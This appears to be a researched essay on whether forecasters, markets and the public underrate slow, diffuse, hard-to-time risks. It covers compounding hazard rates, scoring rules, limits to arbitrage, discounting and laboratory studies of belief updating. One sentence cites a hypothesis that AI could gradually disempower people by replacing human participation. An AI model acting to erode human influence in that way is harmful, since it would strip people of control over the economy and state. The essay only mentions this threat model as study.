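# Do Forecasters Underrate Slow, Diffuse Risks? The Evidence and What It Means for AI

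## What slow, diffuse risks are and how to tell whether a forecast is too low

Slow, diffuse risks are possible harms that build up over years, affect many people and have no clear date. Common examples are rising seas, antibiotic resistance and the decay of political institutions. A recurring claim in psychology, finance and AI safety is that forecasters, including market traders, expert panels and members of the public on prediction websites, give such risks too little weight. Testing this claim requires first defining "too little weight", because the phrase can mean several things and only one of them is an error in predicting the future.

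In *Missing the Slow Train*, an essay on "Slow Problems", Olson (2016) pointed out that the world's forests were shrinking by just under 1 percent a year, which sounds negligible but came to more than 28 million acres annually. Warming had averaged 0.13°C per decade over the previous fifty years, while projections for the end of the century ran as high as 4.8°C. Olson also cites the policy researcher David Rejeski's rule of thumb that changes slower than roughly 2 to 3 percent a year escape political and public notice. But that rule is about attention, and people can ignore a problem even if they would forecast its course quite accurately when asked.

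### Slow, diffuse and hard to time

A *slow-onset risk* is a harm that builds up over years or decades rather than arriving in one event. A sea cliff that loses a metre a year is a small example. On most days nothing seems to happen, but eventually the cottage at the top is gone. *Disaster*, a 2017 entry in the terminology of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), has a similar definition. It lists drought, desertification, sea-level rise and epidemic disease as slow-onset, and earthquakes and chemical explosions as sudden-onset.

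A *diffuse risk* is a harm spread over many people, places or institutions, so that no single loss stands out. One example is seasonal influenza, which sometimes kills more than 40,000 people in a year in the United States, Olson notes, but causes far less alarm than a terrorist attack with a few dozen victims would.

A *hard-to-time risk* is a harm whose direction people can foresee but whose date they cannot. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the example of a house on a hill. Structural engineers cannot say when it will slide, but they can estimate how fast the risk rises with the slope, the soil and the severity of storms. River floods are also hard to time. On the Embarras River in Illinois, floods of a size that occurs about once a decade on average have come anywhere from 4 to 28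 years apart, according to the US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*.

These properties often occur together, but none of them implies the others. The harm to the cottage is slow, but it falls on one owner, and if the cliff retreats steadily, anyone with a tape measure can estimate the year it will reach the cottage. Influenza is diffuse, but it comes every winter and a season is over in months, so it is not slow on a scale of decades (UNDRR classifies it differently and includes epidemics on its slow-onset list). The date of the slide that threatens the house on the hill is hard to predict, but the slide takes minutes and affects one household.

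If people misjudge slow risks, the error is probably in how they add up many small changes, while errors about diffuse risks probably come from what people notice and remember. A forecaster may also be entirely right about a hard-to-time harm without ever reaching a date when anyone can confirm it. A study of houses on a floodplain therefore tests something different from a study of sea-level rise, even where both concern flooded homes.

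Gradual disempowerment by AI would have all three properties. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation, with no sudden takeover.

### What "discounting a risk" can mean

People who complain that society discounts a slow risk may mean that it underestimates the probability, that it values future harm less than the same harm today, or that whoever could act has no reason to. Only the first is a forecasting error. The other two can cause just as much neglect even when forecasts are accurate.

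Suppose an owner faces a 40% chance of losing $100,000 in 25 years. The expected loss is $40,000. If the owner knows this and discounts future money at 3% a year, the expected loss is worth $40,000 / 1.03^25 today, or about $19,000. A second owner faces the same risk and doesn't discount at all, but thinks the chance is only 19%, and so also values the loss at $19,000. Both would pay about the same for protection, so we can't tell from that amount alone whether an owner is underestimating the risk or discounting the future.

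Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, argued in the speech *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon* (Carney, 2015) that the catastrophic effects of climate change lie beyond the horizons of most decision-makers and impose a cost on later generations that the present one has "no direct incentive to fix". Carney said that monetary policy looks two to three years ahead and financial-stability policy about a decade. A central banker could therefore have an accurate 25-year forecast but no mandate to use it.

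Much writing on the subject doesn't distinguish between these meanings. Olson, for example, lists undervaluing the future alongside availability bias, the habit of judging by whatever evidence comes most readily to mind. Availability bias can lower the probability a forecaster gives, but undervaluing the future doesn't change it.

### From a yearly chance to a cumulative one

Forecasters often state a long-running risk as a small chance per year. The *hazard rate* is the chance that an event happens in one period, given that it has not happened yet, and the *cumulative risk* is the chance that it happens at least once over several periods. To get from one to the other, start with the chance of escaping. If the hazard rate is f, a year passes without the event with probability 1 − f, and T years in a row do so with probability (1 − f)^T. The cumulative risk P is whatever remains:

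P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

An event with a 2% chance of happening each year has about an 18% chance of happening at least once in 10 years and about a 40% chance in 25. The USGS gives the example of a house with a 1% yearly chance of flooding, which has a 26% chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage.

Tetlock and colleagues describe two shortcuts that people take instead of using the formula. Some add up the yearly chances, which gives too high a figure. A 1% annual chance of nuclear war becomes a certainty over a century, while the formula gives 63.4%. Others average the yearly chances, which leaves the risk for the whole century at 1%. Adding causes only a small error over short periods (20% rather than 18% in the ten-year case above), but averaging gives a figure that is far too low almost immediately.

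The formula is valid only if the hazard rate stays constant and each year is independent of the last, and both conditions can fail. USGS warns that what was once a 100-year flood may no longer be one, because paved land, new reservoirs and long-term climate patterns alter the yearly odds. If a 2% hazard doubles to 4% after the tenth year, the 25-year risk is 56% instead of 40%. Doubt about the rate, by contrast, lowers the long-range risk. If a forecaster thinks the yearly hazard is equally likely to be zero or 4%, the average is still 2%, but the 25-year risk is half of 64%, or 32%. So a long-range forecast somewhat below the formula's answer may reflect sensible doubt about the short-range number, and the formula alone is not enough to show that the forecast is wrong.

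### Scoring a probability

One outcome can rarely show that a probability was wrong. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the forecaster may have been unlucky. Measuring *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, requires many forecasts. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance to each of fifty events is calibrated at that level if five of them happen. If fifteen happen, the forecasts were 20 percentage points too low.

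However, a forecaster who always states the base rate, the overall frequency of such events, can be perfectly calibrated and have no idea which ones will occur. The *Brier score* penalises that ignorance too. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions, so lower is better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Brier devised the score at the US Weather Bureau. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds the errors on "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are double the modern ones. In its example, ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19 on that doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecast of 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

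The *logarithmic score* is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not, where f is now the stated probability. Someone who put 80% on an event that did not happen gets 1.61, and someone who put 30% on it gets 0.36. A forecast of zero for an event that does happen gets an infinite penalty.

Both rules are *proper*, which means that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Under an improper rule, a forecaster might report a low number just to get a better score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) warn in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. The difference is large for rare harms. Suppose the true chance is 10% and a forecaster says 1%. The expected Brier score is 0.098, only 9 percent worse than the 0.090 for a forecast of 10%.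 The expected logarithmic score rises from 0.33 to 0.47, which is more than 40 percent worse. A study that reports only Brier scores can therefore make a serious underestimate look minor.

### Three tests of underweighting

Financial economists look for *return predictability*, which means that public information predicts later returns. Suppose a published population projection implies that demand for a company's product will fall in fifteen years. If investors account for this immediately, the share price drops now and later returns are ordinary. If the price instead falls gradually over the following years, anyone who read the projection could have profited by selling early. This is *underreaction*, which means that the price initially moved less than the new information warranted.

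Testing whether returns are predictable doesn't require knowing what a share was really worth. The new edition of *The Winner's Curse*, excerpted in Fortune (2025), separates the idea that investors can hardly beat the market from the idea that prices are correct, and asks how anyone would ever know the latter. But unusual returns may be compensation for bearing risk, or the years studied may happen not to include a disaster that investors had allowed for, which economists call a "peso problem". The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) explains that prices depend on unlikely extreme outcomes as well as likely ones, which can make a market look flawed when it is not. The test also doesn't cover harms that never affect the price of a traded asset.

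Scored probabilities measure belief directly. Researchers collect many forecasts, wait, and check whether the harms happened more often than the forecasters said. Everyone can score well on easy questions, so researchers also need a comparison. For slow variables, they usually use the *no-change baseline*, which forecasts that everything will stay as it is. This baseline is hard to beat on rare events. If 5 percent of the events on a list occur, forecasting zero for all of them earns a Brier score of 0.05. Tetlock and colleagues also used a baseline that forecast the rate at which the events later occurred, which no forecaster knew at the time. The weakness of scored probabilities is the sample, because one war can settle several questions about neighbouring countries, and forty such questions then provide far less evidence than forty independent trials.

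The remaining test compares a price with a model of the damage. A house with a 1% yearly chance of a flood that would cost $100,000 has expected damage of $1,000 a year, worth $20,000 today at a discount rate of 5%. If the house sells for only $8,000 less than an identical one on higher ground, the price difference is $12,000 smaller than the model implies. Researchers can make this comparison before any flood has come, which is harder with the other two methods. But the result depends on the model's assumptions. At a discount rate of 10%, the expected damage is worth $10,000 and most of the gap disappears. Insurance or public compensation would also shrink the gap, since the owner would not bear the whole loss. Damage models also go out of date. Carney cited estimates that insurers' models might understate losses by as much as 50% if recent weather proved to be the new normal. Even a gap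 that remains after accounting for all this doesn't solve the puzzle of the two owners, because a buyer who discounts steeply can pay the same as one who thinks the flood unlikely.

Of these methods, only scored probabilities isolate the forecasting error. They are also the hardest to come by for slow risks.

### Why long-range forecasts are hard to score

These risks are hard to judge partly because many of the harms have not happened yet. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of a simple rule. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, its probability could still be as high as 3/n, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval (for n above 30). If we count years instead of operations and assume the yearly risk is constant, fifty years without the harm are compatible with a yearly risk of 6%, which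 compounds to a 79% chance of it happening in the next 25 years. They are also compatible with a risk close to zero.

Quiet periods can also make the worse forecaster look better. With a true hazard of 2% a year, there is a 60% chance that nothing happens in 25 years. In that case, a forecaster who correctly said 40% gets a Brier score of 0.16, and one who said 5% gets 0.0025. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster who was right about the risk will score worse more often than not. Scoring forecasters on many separate questions would correct this, but there is only one climate and a limited number of states.

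Long-range forecasts often can't be scored even after their dates have passed. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, but mostly found obstacles to assessing it. Many forecasts were too vague. One from 1964 was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would appear between 1971 and 1991, which could be true of different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Other forecasts were precise, but the data to check them were missing or contradictory. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, the two available sources gave different figures, and one of them counted from age 15. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, without which calibration can't be measured, and there was seldom a baseline to show how hard the questions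 had been.

The incentives were also weak. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent exercises ever went back to check them. Few studies had a design that could show why one method did better than another. Muehlhauser was also unsure how far any lesson would apply to other kinds of questions, such as a grantmaker's hurried guesses about its own projects.

How a forecast is judged also depends heavily on its *resolution criteria*, the written conditions that decide whether a forecast question counts as yes or no. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker for which Muehlhauser wrote, commissioned a new evaluation of old long-range forecasts. One forecast, from 1978, put employment among Canadian women aged 15 to 64 at 55.2% in 1990, and the true figure was 58.5%. The evaluators read the forecast as a claim about when the rate would first reach 55.2%. That happened around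 1985, so they marked the forecast wrong, though most readers would have called it a near miss.

Such disputes are likely when a harm is gradual, because there is no obvious moment when the answer changes from no to yes. In *Challenges Associated with Creeping Disasters in Disaster Risk Science and Practice*, Staupe-Delgado and Rubin list measurement and deciding when such a disaster is over among the problems that need particular attention. Muehlhauser describes one workaround, which is to word the question loosely and name a panel of judges to settle it later. Forecasters then have to predict how the judges will rule as well as what will happen.

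## Theory: how a risk can be underpriced even when people judge it correctly

The price of a house or a share may fail to reflect a slow risk even when the people best placed to judge the risk have done so correctly. Sometimes less careful buyers hold the price up, and better-informed traders don't find it profitable to correct it. In other cases, nobody has made a mistake. Either way, a researcher who treats the price as a forecast will conclude that people think the harm is unlikely, so we need to know which observations would distinguish these explanations from simple misjudgment.

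### The cost of waiting for a fall

Traders who think an asset is overpriced can *sell it short*, meaning they borrow it, sell it and hope to buy it back for less before returning it. Suppose informed traders know that an asset's price will eventually fall by 20%, and the fall has a 5% chance of happening in any given year. Until then, the asset earns an ordinary return. A short seller can expect to gain 5% × 20%, or 1% of the asset's price, per year. If the position costs 2% a year to hold, the trade loses money on average, so nobody corrects the price. The average wait for the fall is 20 years, over which the short seller would pay 40% of the asset's price to gain 20%.

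Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002), in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, derive the general condition. A trader acts only once

h × β = c

where h is the hazard rate of the price correction, β is the size of the overpricing and c is the yearly holding cost. Any overpricing smaller than c/h therefore survives. With a holding cost of 2% and an even chance of a correction each year, the limit is 4%. If the yearly chance is 5%, the limit is 40%. Hard-to-time risks are thus the ones for which this kind of trading disciplines prices least.

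Holding a short position costs money. Short sellers must leave the proceeds of the sale in an account that pays little or no interest, put up extra collateral and, if the shares are scarce, pay a fee to borrow them. The lender may also demand the shares back at a bad moment. Traders who bet that an asset is too cheap face some of these problems, but short sellers face more, so Abreu and Brunnermeier expect overpricing to last longer than underpricing. An asset whose buyers ignore a risk is overpriced, so by this argument the error would tend to last longer. Bettors in prediction markets have a similar problem when their money is locked up for years, and a bet on a catastrophe is worth little if the winner can't enjoy the payout.

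An owner who sees the danger can sell without borrowing. But someone has to buy, and the price stays high as long as enough buyers disagree about the danger. In the 2002 model, these buyers are "behavioral traders" who continue to believe that nothing has changed. The theory explains why other people's errors persist, but not how they arise.

### Impatient clients and traders who wait for each other

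Professional traders mostly invest other people's money, which makes waiting harder still. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, describe two identical German bond futures, one priced at DM240,000 in London and the other at DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys the first, sells the second and deposits DM6,500 as security. If the Frankfurt price then rises to DM250,000, the trade has become more attractive, but the trader must immediately pay the exchange another DM5,000. Clients who don't understand the strategy see only a loss. They can't tell bad luck from incompetence, so they may reasonably withdraw their money, which can force the trader to close the position just when it is most promising.

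Something like this happened with American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Many investors who specialised in cheap stocks bought the shares as they fell. The shares kept falling, and these investors lost most of the money they managed and had to sell. The shares later did very well, but many of the funds did not last long enough to benefit. Shleifer and Vishny expect the problem to be worst where uncertainty is large and slow to resolve, because clients judge a manager over a year or two, and a bet that is excellent over a decade can look poor in that time.

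Even traders with long-term funding may wait for each other to sell. In the 2002 model, the price falls only after a critical share of informed traders have sold, and they learn of the overpricing one after another without knowing how early they are. If the news takes two years to reach everyone, at the end of that time the first trader to hear knows that all the others know, but the last thinks she may have been the first. It never becomes common knowledge that the price is wrong, so traders have no obvious date for selling together. Each trader delays to save holding costs, which makes an early correction less likely and gives the others more reason to delay. This happens even though the model guarantees a correction by a finite date.

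Waiting can also be profitable while the price is still rising. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) shows that informed investors may ride a bubble that they could end by acting together. It cites two hedge funds from the internet boom. The Tiger fund refused to buy technology stocks and closed because its returns could not keep up with theirs. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran the $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, held the stocks despite knowing that they were overvalued, but he misjudged when they would fall ("We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth"). He resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses.

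If limits to arbitrage keep a price too high, the overpricing should be greatest where short selling is expensive. It should shrink when borrowing fees fall or when someone sets a date for the correction, even without news about the risk. If informed traders instead think the price is unlikely to fall, cheaper borrowing won't make them sell short.

Defenders of efficient markets reply that a visible mispricing should attract capital, because a very large number of investors could together move the price while each taking a position too small to carry much risk. Shleifer and Vishny answer that few people have the knowledge to do this, and that specialists in one market rarely have the experience or reputation to raise money to trade in another. They concede that well-understood anomalies should fade, but think this takes a long time when returns are noisy.

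Traders may also be able to speed up a correction. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage* reports that investors with little capital have researched overvalued companies, published their findings and profited as the price fell. Publication raises h, the yearly chance of a correction. If h rises from 5% to 50%, the expected gain in the example goes from 1% to 10% a year, well above the holding cost. But this depends on readers being able to check the claim soon, as they can with a company's accounts but usually can't with its prospects in 2050. Abreu and Brunnermeier were generally sceptical of such announcements, because any trader with a position would like to move the price, which gives others reason to be suspicious.

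### Horizons shorter than the risk

Analysts and rating agencies may have sensible long-range beliefs and still not use them, because their work concerns the next few years. *All Swans Are Black in the Dark* (Naqvi, Burke and colleagues, 2017) examined stock analysts' cash-flow forecasts in a Bloomberg database. About 94% were for the next five years and under 1% for ten or more years ahead. Yet only around 15% of a typical share's value came from income in those five years. To value the rest, analysts usually assumed steady growth at a rate based on the whole economy. Such a model would have no separate entry for a harm expected in year 12.

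A distant harm could still enter a company's valuation through the growth rate. If a company's income grows at a rate g forever and investors discount it at a rate r, the company is worth next year's income divided by r − g. With r at 8% and g at 3%, that is 20 times income. Lowering g to 2% makes it 16.7 times, a sixth less. One senior analyst told the researchers that analysts do adjust by 1 or 2 percentage points for long-term risks. Others said they used cash-flow models mainly to justify a price they had reached by other means. So the short forecasts show that analysts seldom study distant harms in detail, but not that share prices omit them. The 2° Investing Initiative, the think tank that published the study, also campaigns for longer-term analysis.

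The evidence on credit ratings is more direct. In the "tragedy of the horizon" speech, Carney also noted that ratings typically cover only the next three to five years. In a 2015 guide to environmental risks that Naqvi and colleagues describe, Moody's classed car manufacturers as clearly exposed but implied no change to their ratings, because material effects were unlikely within three years. Piloiu, Reichmann and Resch (2025), in *Credit Ratings*, a post on the European Central Bank's blog, reported that climate risks affected fewer than 4% of the ratings that euro-area central banks produce themselves, typically by a single grade. They gave short rating horizons as one reason, alongside insurance and borrowers' strong finances. An investor who uses a five-year rating to choose a thirty-year bond may be making a mistake, even if the rating is right to leave out a flood in 2050.

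The standard reply is that short horizons need not matter in a market. Someone who plans to hold a share for one year cares about its price next year, which depends on what the next buyer expects of later years. On this view, described in *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, the share price rises as soon as a company announces a valuable project, even if the project won't pay off for many years. A distant harm should lower the price in the same way. The 15% figure partly supports this argument, because it means investors pay mostly for income more than five years away.

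But the argument needs an unbroken chain of traders who act on the same information. Dow and Gorton (1993), in *Arbitrage Chains*, model what happens when the chain may break. Suppose that traders hold positions for two years and one of them learns of a harm due in ten. To profit, she needs a second trader to sell on the same information in two years, and that trader will need a third two years later. Four successors must appear before the harm arrives. If each has an 80% chance of appearing, the chain is complete only 41% of the time. In their model, informed traders do nothing until the event is close enough for trading to be worthwhile.

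If short horizons are responsible for the underpricing, prices and ratings should fall when the harm comes within the usual three to five years, with or without news, whereas if people had misjudged the risk, prices should fall when new evidence changes their minds. Asking analysts for a twenty-year probability would also help distinguish the two explanations, since those who give an accurate one haven't misjudged the risk.

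### Optimists own the exposed assets

People may also judge a risk correctly on average while the price reflects the views of only a minority. According to Bart and Masse's *Divergence of Opinion and Risk* (1981), the economist Edward Miller argued that a stock's price reflects only the expectations of the most optimistic investors, who are the ones trading it.

In a simple example, twenty identical coastal houses are for sale and ninety people each want to buy one. All of them would pay $300,000 for a house with no flood risk. Thirty expect no flood losses, thirty expect losses worth $20,000 today, and thirty expect losses worth $40,000. If the correct figure is $20,000, the buyers' average estimate is exactly right. But the thirty optimists can outbid everyone else for all twenty houses, so the houses sell for $300,000, with no discount for flooding. The pessimists can't sell houses short,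 so their estimates don't affect the price. If there were forty houses, the last ten would go to people in the middle group, and the price would drop to $280,000.

The prediction depends on that obstacle to short selling. Doukas describes a rival line of research in which short selling is unrestricted and greater disagreement goes with a lower price relative to true value. In one version, investors lack information, which makes a security riskier to hold. We therefore can't infer from disagreement alone whether a price is too high or too low.

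A survey can distinguish Miller's mechanism from general misjudgment if it includes people who decided not to buy. The two explanations would look the same in a survey of owners alone. If Miller's mechanism is at work, the average answer should be close to the truth, and owners should be less worried than everyone else. The price should also drop if builders add more houses than the optimists want, even if nobody's beliefs change.

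According to the efficient-market view, optimists who overpay will lose money and eventually have less influence on prices. That is plausible when losses come quickly. But if the harm is thirty years away, an optimist can live in the house or rent it out for decades before any loss, and may sell it to another optimist first.

### Distant losses are small today

A price can also be correct and look too high because buyers discount distant losses. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a loss 30 years away counts today for about 23% of its size, so a 40% chance of a $100,000 loss at that date lowers the price of a house by about $9,300. On a $300,000 house that is 3%, which is easy to miss among the other differences between two properties. A researcher who forgot about discounting would conclude that buyers put the chance at 9% rather than 40%.

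A researcher who discounts must also know the buyers' discount rate, since the same $9,300 implies a 22% chance at 3% a year and a 70% chance at 7%. If the amount at stake also grows by 2% a year until the harm arrives, a loss 30 years away counts for 42% of its current size instead of 23%. This growth matters for companies because their investors are paying largely for it.

As the date approaches, the price difference should widen even if nobody learns anything. After 20 years, with 10 still to go, the 40% chance of loss should lower the price by about $24,600. This widening could look like buyers belatedly noticing the risk, so one check is their returns, which would be normal if they had priced the risk correctly all along and unusually low if they had underreacted. Another check is to compare similar assets that face the same harm at different dates. At a 5% discount rate, a loss in 10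 years should lower the price about 2.7 times as much as one in 30 years.

Investors have no reason to trade against this kind of small discount, because the price is already fair. A short seller who bet against the house would be paying to take on risk with no mispricing to profit from.

### Expecting someone else to pay

If the buyer of the house above expects the state to cover three quarters of the damage, the discount falls from $9,300 to $2,300, even when the buyer agrees with the engineers about the chance of a flood.

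Carney described Flood Re, a publicly backed British scheme that gives half a million of the most exposed homes access to affordable flood insurance. He contrasted it with extreme cases in the Caribbean, where storms had left householders unable to buy private cover. Mortgage lending dried up, house values collapsed and people abandoned whole neighbourhoods. The comparison suggests that if a price is high because buyers expect a rescue, it should fall when a government or insurer withdraws its support, even if the physical danger hasn't changed. Buyers who had overlooked the danger would have no reason to pay less, unless the announcement alerted them to it.

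Traders can't profit from the gap between the price and the full damage as long as the rescue would really happen. Taxpayers bear the rest of the loss, so an efficient-market economist would look for the missing risk in government finances. But people can be wrong to expect a rescue. General insurers mostly sell short-term policies, so a low premium this year doesn't guarantee cover in 2050. After two hurricanes struck the United States in 1992, premiums rose by up to 40% in some parts of Florida.

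The rescuer may also get into trouble at the same time as those it is meant to rescue. According to IEEFA, a research institute that studies energy finance, rating agencies had given Pakistani public utilities higher ratings because they expected government support. When floods weakened the country's finances in 2022, the agencies downgraded the government, and the utilities' ratings fell with it.

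## Laboratory experiments on gradual change and accumulating risk

Borrowing fees, impatient clients and expected rescues can all keep a price from reflecting a risk. Laboratory experiments remove these influences. Participants state a probability, and the experimenter can calculate the right answer. If their estimates are still too low, the problem is their judgment. In these experiments, people sometimes underestimate and sometimes overestimate probabilities, depending on the kind of evidence they see.

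### Noticing that a process has changed

In the experiments in *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005), participants watched a computer draw coloured balls from a bin of mostly red ones. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue ones. Participants knew the chance of a switch per draw and the mix of colours in each bin. After each draw, they stated the probability that the switch had already happened.

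*Understanding under- and over-reaction* (Massey and Wu, 2003) gives an example in which the first ball is red and the next two are blue. The process is stable and the signals are noisy: the chance of a switch is 2% per draw, the red bin holds 60% red balls, and the blue bin holds 60% blue balls. After the red ball, the probability that the computer has switched to the blue bin is about 1%. The computer then has another 2% chance to switch, which raises the probability to 3.3%. A blue ball is 1.5 times as likely to come from the blue bin as from the red one, so the second ball raises the odds by half, and the probability reaches 5%. After the third ball it is 10%.

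In an unstable process with precise signals, the chance of a switch is 20% per draw and the bins are 90% red and 90% blue. Drawing a blue ball is nine times as likely from the blue bin as from the red one. The same three balls now give probabilities of 3%, 72% and 97%.

Someone who looked only at the balls might say 50% in both cases, which is 40 points too high for the stable process and 47 points too low for the unstable one. Massey and Wu call this *system neglect*, meaning that people attend to the latest signal but too little to the stability of the underlying process and the reliability of its signals. The theory predicts the most underreaction when the process is unstable and the signals are precise, and the most overreaction when the process is stable and the signals are noisy. It does not predict whether people underreact overall.

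In the main experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago each judged 18 sequences of ten balls and earned more for accurate answers. After a blue ball, the median participant raised their probability estimate by 8 points, when the correct rise was 16. The median rise was 12 points instead of 23 in the most unstable and precise condition, and 2 instead of 6 in the most stable and noisy one. By this median measure, participants underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions. But Massey and Wu had earlier analyzed the same experiment using means and found overreaction in six conditions, most of all in the stable, noisy one. The differences between conditions are therefore better established than whether people underreact or overreact overall.

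Random error could explain part of the pattern, because someone who should say 97% has much more room to err downwards than upwards. Massey and Wu therefore gave 32 other students sequences for which the right answer was always near 40, 50 or 60%. The pattern remained, and 29 of the 32 showed it in most comparisons. In a third experiment, 50 students only had to predict the colour of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. In the stable, noisy condition they did so when the probability of a switch was on average 11%, and in the unstable, precise condition they waited until it was 90%. Overall, they changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have.

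*Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* (Wang, Wu and Wu, 2026) replicated the pattern with 30 people in a brain scanner. On average, they treated a 1% chance of a switch per draw as if it were 3.7%, and a 10% chance as if it were 6.5%. Over ten draws, these errors would make a cumulative risk of 10% seem like 31%, and one of 65% seem like 49%.

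This implies that people will overreact to many slow risks. Long-established political institutions rarely collapse, and yearly indicators of their health are noisy, so system neglect should make people too quick to see decay. People are more likely to underreact where conditions change often and the data are good. Massey and Wu expect an electricity company to overreact to rumours of new regulation, and a technology company to underreact to the latest market data. However, conditions in these experiments switch abruptly, while a slow-onset harm may build up without any such switch.

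### Weak signals and strong ones

Gradual change often produces weak evidence. One warm summer, for example, only slightly changes the odds that the climate is warming quickly. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. A simple theory of neglect would instead predict that people ignore weak evidence.

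In their first experiment, a computer picked one of two decks of cards at random and showed each of 500 online participants the suit of one card. If 52.5% of the cards in one deck are diamonds and 47.5% in the other, seeing a diamond should raise the probability of the first deck from 50% to 52.5%. If the shares are 95.3% and 4.7%, it should raise it to 95.3%. The strength of such a signal is

S = ln(p / (1 − p))

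where p is the larger share. On average, participants reacted as if the strength were 0.88 × S^0.76. By this formula, the 52.5% signal moves people to 53.8%, and the 95.3% signal moves them only to 88%. Participants treated the very weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. They switched from overreaction to underreaction at a share of about 64%. Comparable earlier experiments had never used single signals weaker than 60%, which helps explain why psychologists had mostly found underreaction.

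The result held in a second experiment with 500 people, in which the decks were not always equally likely. It also held for 500 basketball fans, who overreacted to baskets in the first quarter of a game, when a basket reveals little about who will win, and underreacted to those in the last quarter. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) independently confirmed many of the patterns from the card experiment.

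Augenblick and colleagues also looked at betting on about 260,000 sports events and at options on the S&P 500 share index. Nobody knows the correct probabilities in these markets, so they compared how much the implied forecasts moved with how much uncertainty disappeared. A forecast that goes from 50% to 60% and back has moved twice without becoming more certain. A good forecaster's predictions will sometimes do this, but over many forecasts the sum of their squared movements must on average equal the reduction in uncertainty. The forecasts implied by option prices moved too much when the outcome was months away, and by the right amount or too little in the last two weeks.

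These findings are evidence against a general tendency to disregard gradual news, but they don't show that people overreact to a long series of weak signals. In another part of the card experiment, participants saw three cards at once and gave them less weight than a single card as strong as all three combined. The 2021 version of *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* notes that the three-card questions always came later, so participants may have reacted less as the session went on. Still, Griffin and Tversky found the same effect in 1992.

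Suppose ten signals, each with a strength of 0.1, point the same way. Together they justify a probability of 73%. Someone who applied the fitted formula to each signal as it arrived would reach 82%. Someone who read about all ten in one report and treated them as a single signal with a strength of 1 would reach only 71%, and the extra discount for multiple signals would lower that further. People may therefore overreact to evidence that arrives in daily headlines but underreact to the same evidence in a ten-year review.

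The theory also assumes that people notice the signal, which is easy when it is a card on a screen. Augenblick and colleagues mention an exception, which is very weak information that people ignore. They also cite research that found underreaction to the mere passage of time, and they would attribute that underreaction to inattention.

News about slow trends may not even be weak evidence. In slides about the paper, Augenblick and colleagues argue that a change in a persistent series is strong evidence about the future because the change will last. If this year's rise in sea level is permanent, it is strong evidence about the level in 2060, so we would expect people to underreact to it. As support, the researchers cite interest rate forecasts, which underreact to news. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) presents a model in which people who neglect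 one feature of a situation overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, but people who neglect several features may overreact to both. The paper reports experiments that support the model. Before applying any of these results to a slow risk, we would need to know which of its features forecasters overlook.

### Growth that compounds

Experiments show underestimation much more consistently when a harm accelerates. Research on *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to underestimate how fast compounding quantities grow, began with an experiment by Wagenaar and Sagaria in 1975. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978), that experiment found that if a quantity multiplies by e^b at each step, people continue the series as if it multiplied by roughly e^(βb), where β is typically below 0.2.

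In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is about 2.7 times the last, so b = 1. After five more steps, the series reaches about 22,000. If β is 0.2, people would expect growth of only 22% per step and a final value of about 400. The title of the 1978 paper indicates that showing people more of the series did not help. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) reports that people did better with decreasing series, but only about a quarter of them met the statistical standard when the series consisted of numbers.

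Researchers found the same bias during the coronavirus pandemic. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the total number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average answers formed nearly a straight line, which was too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) asked online workers around the world to predict case numbers from previous weeks' data. The bias was larger in countries where the epidemic was further along. These countries may have differed in other ways, but the result is no evidence that living through exponential growth teaches people to expect it.

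Knowing about the bias doesn't prevent it either. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83% of participants in one group and 91% in another thought that other people would underestimate the number of cases, and then did so themselves. Giving participants the doubling time instead of the daily growth rate reduced the error. The bias also appears over the time spans that matter for slow risks. In an experiment in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected retirement savings to grow linearly over 40 years, so they greatly underestimated the final balance.

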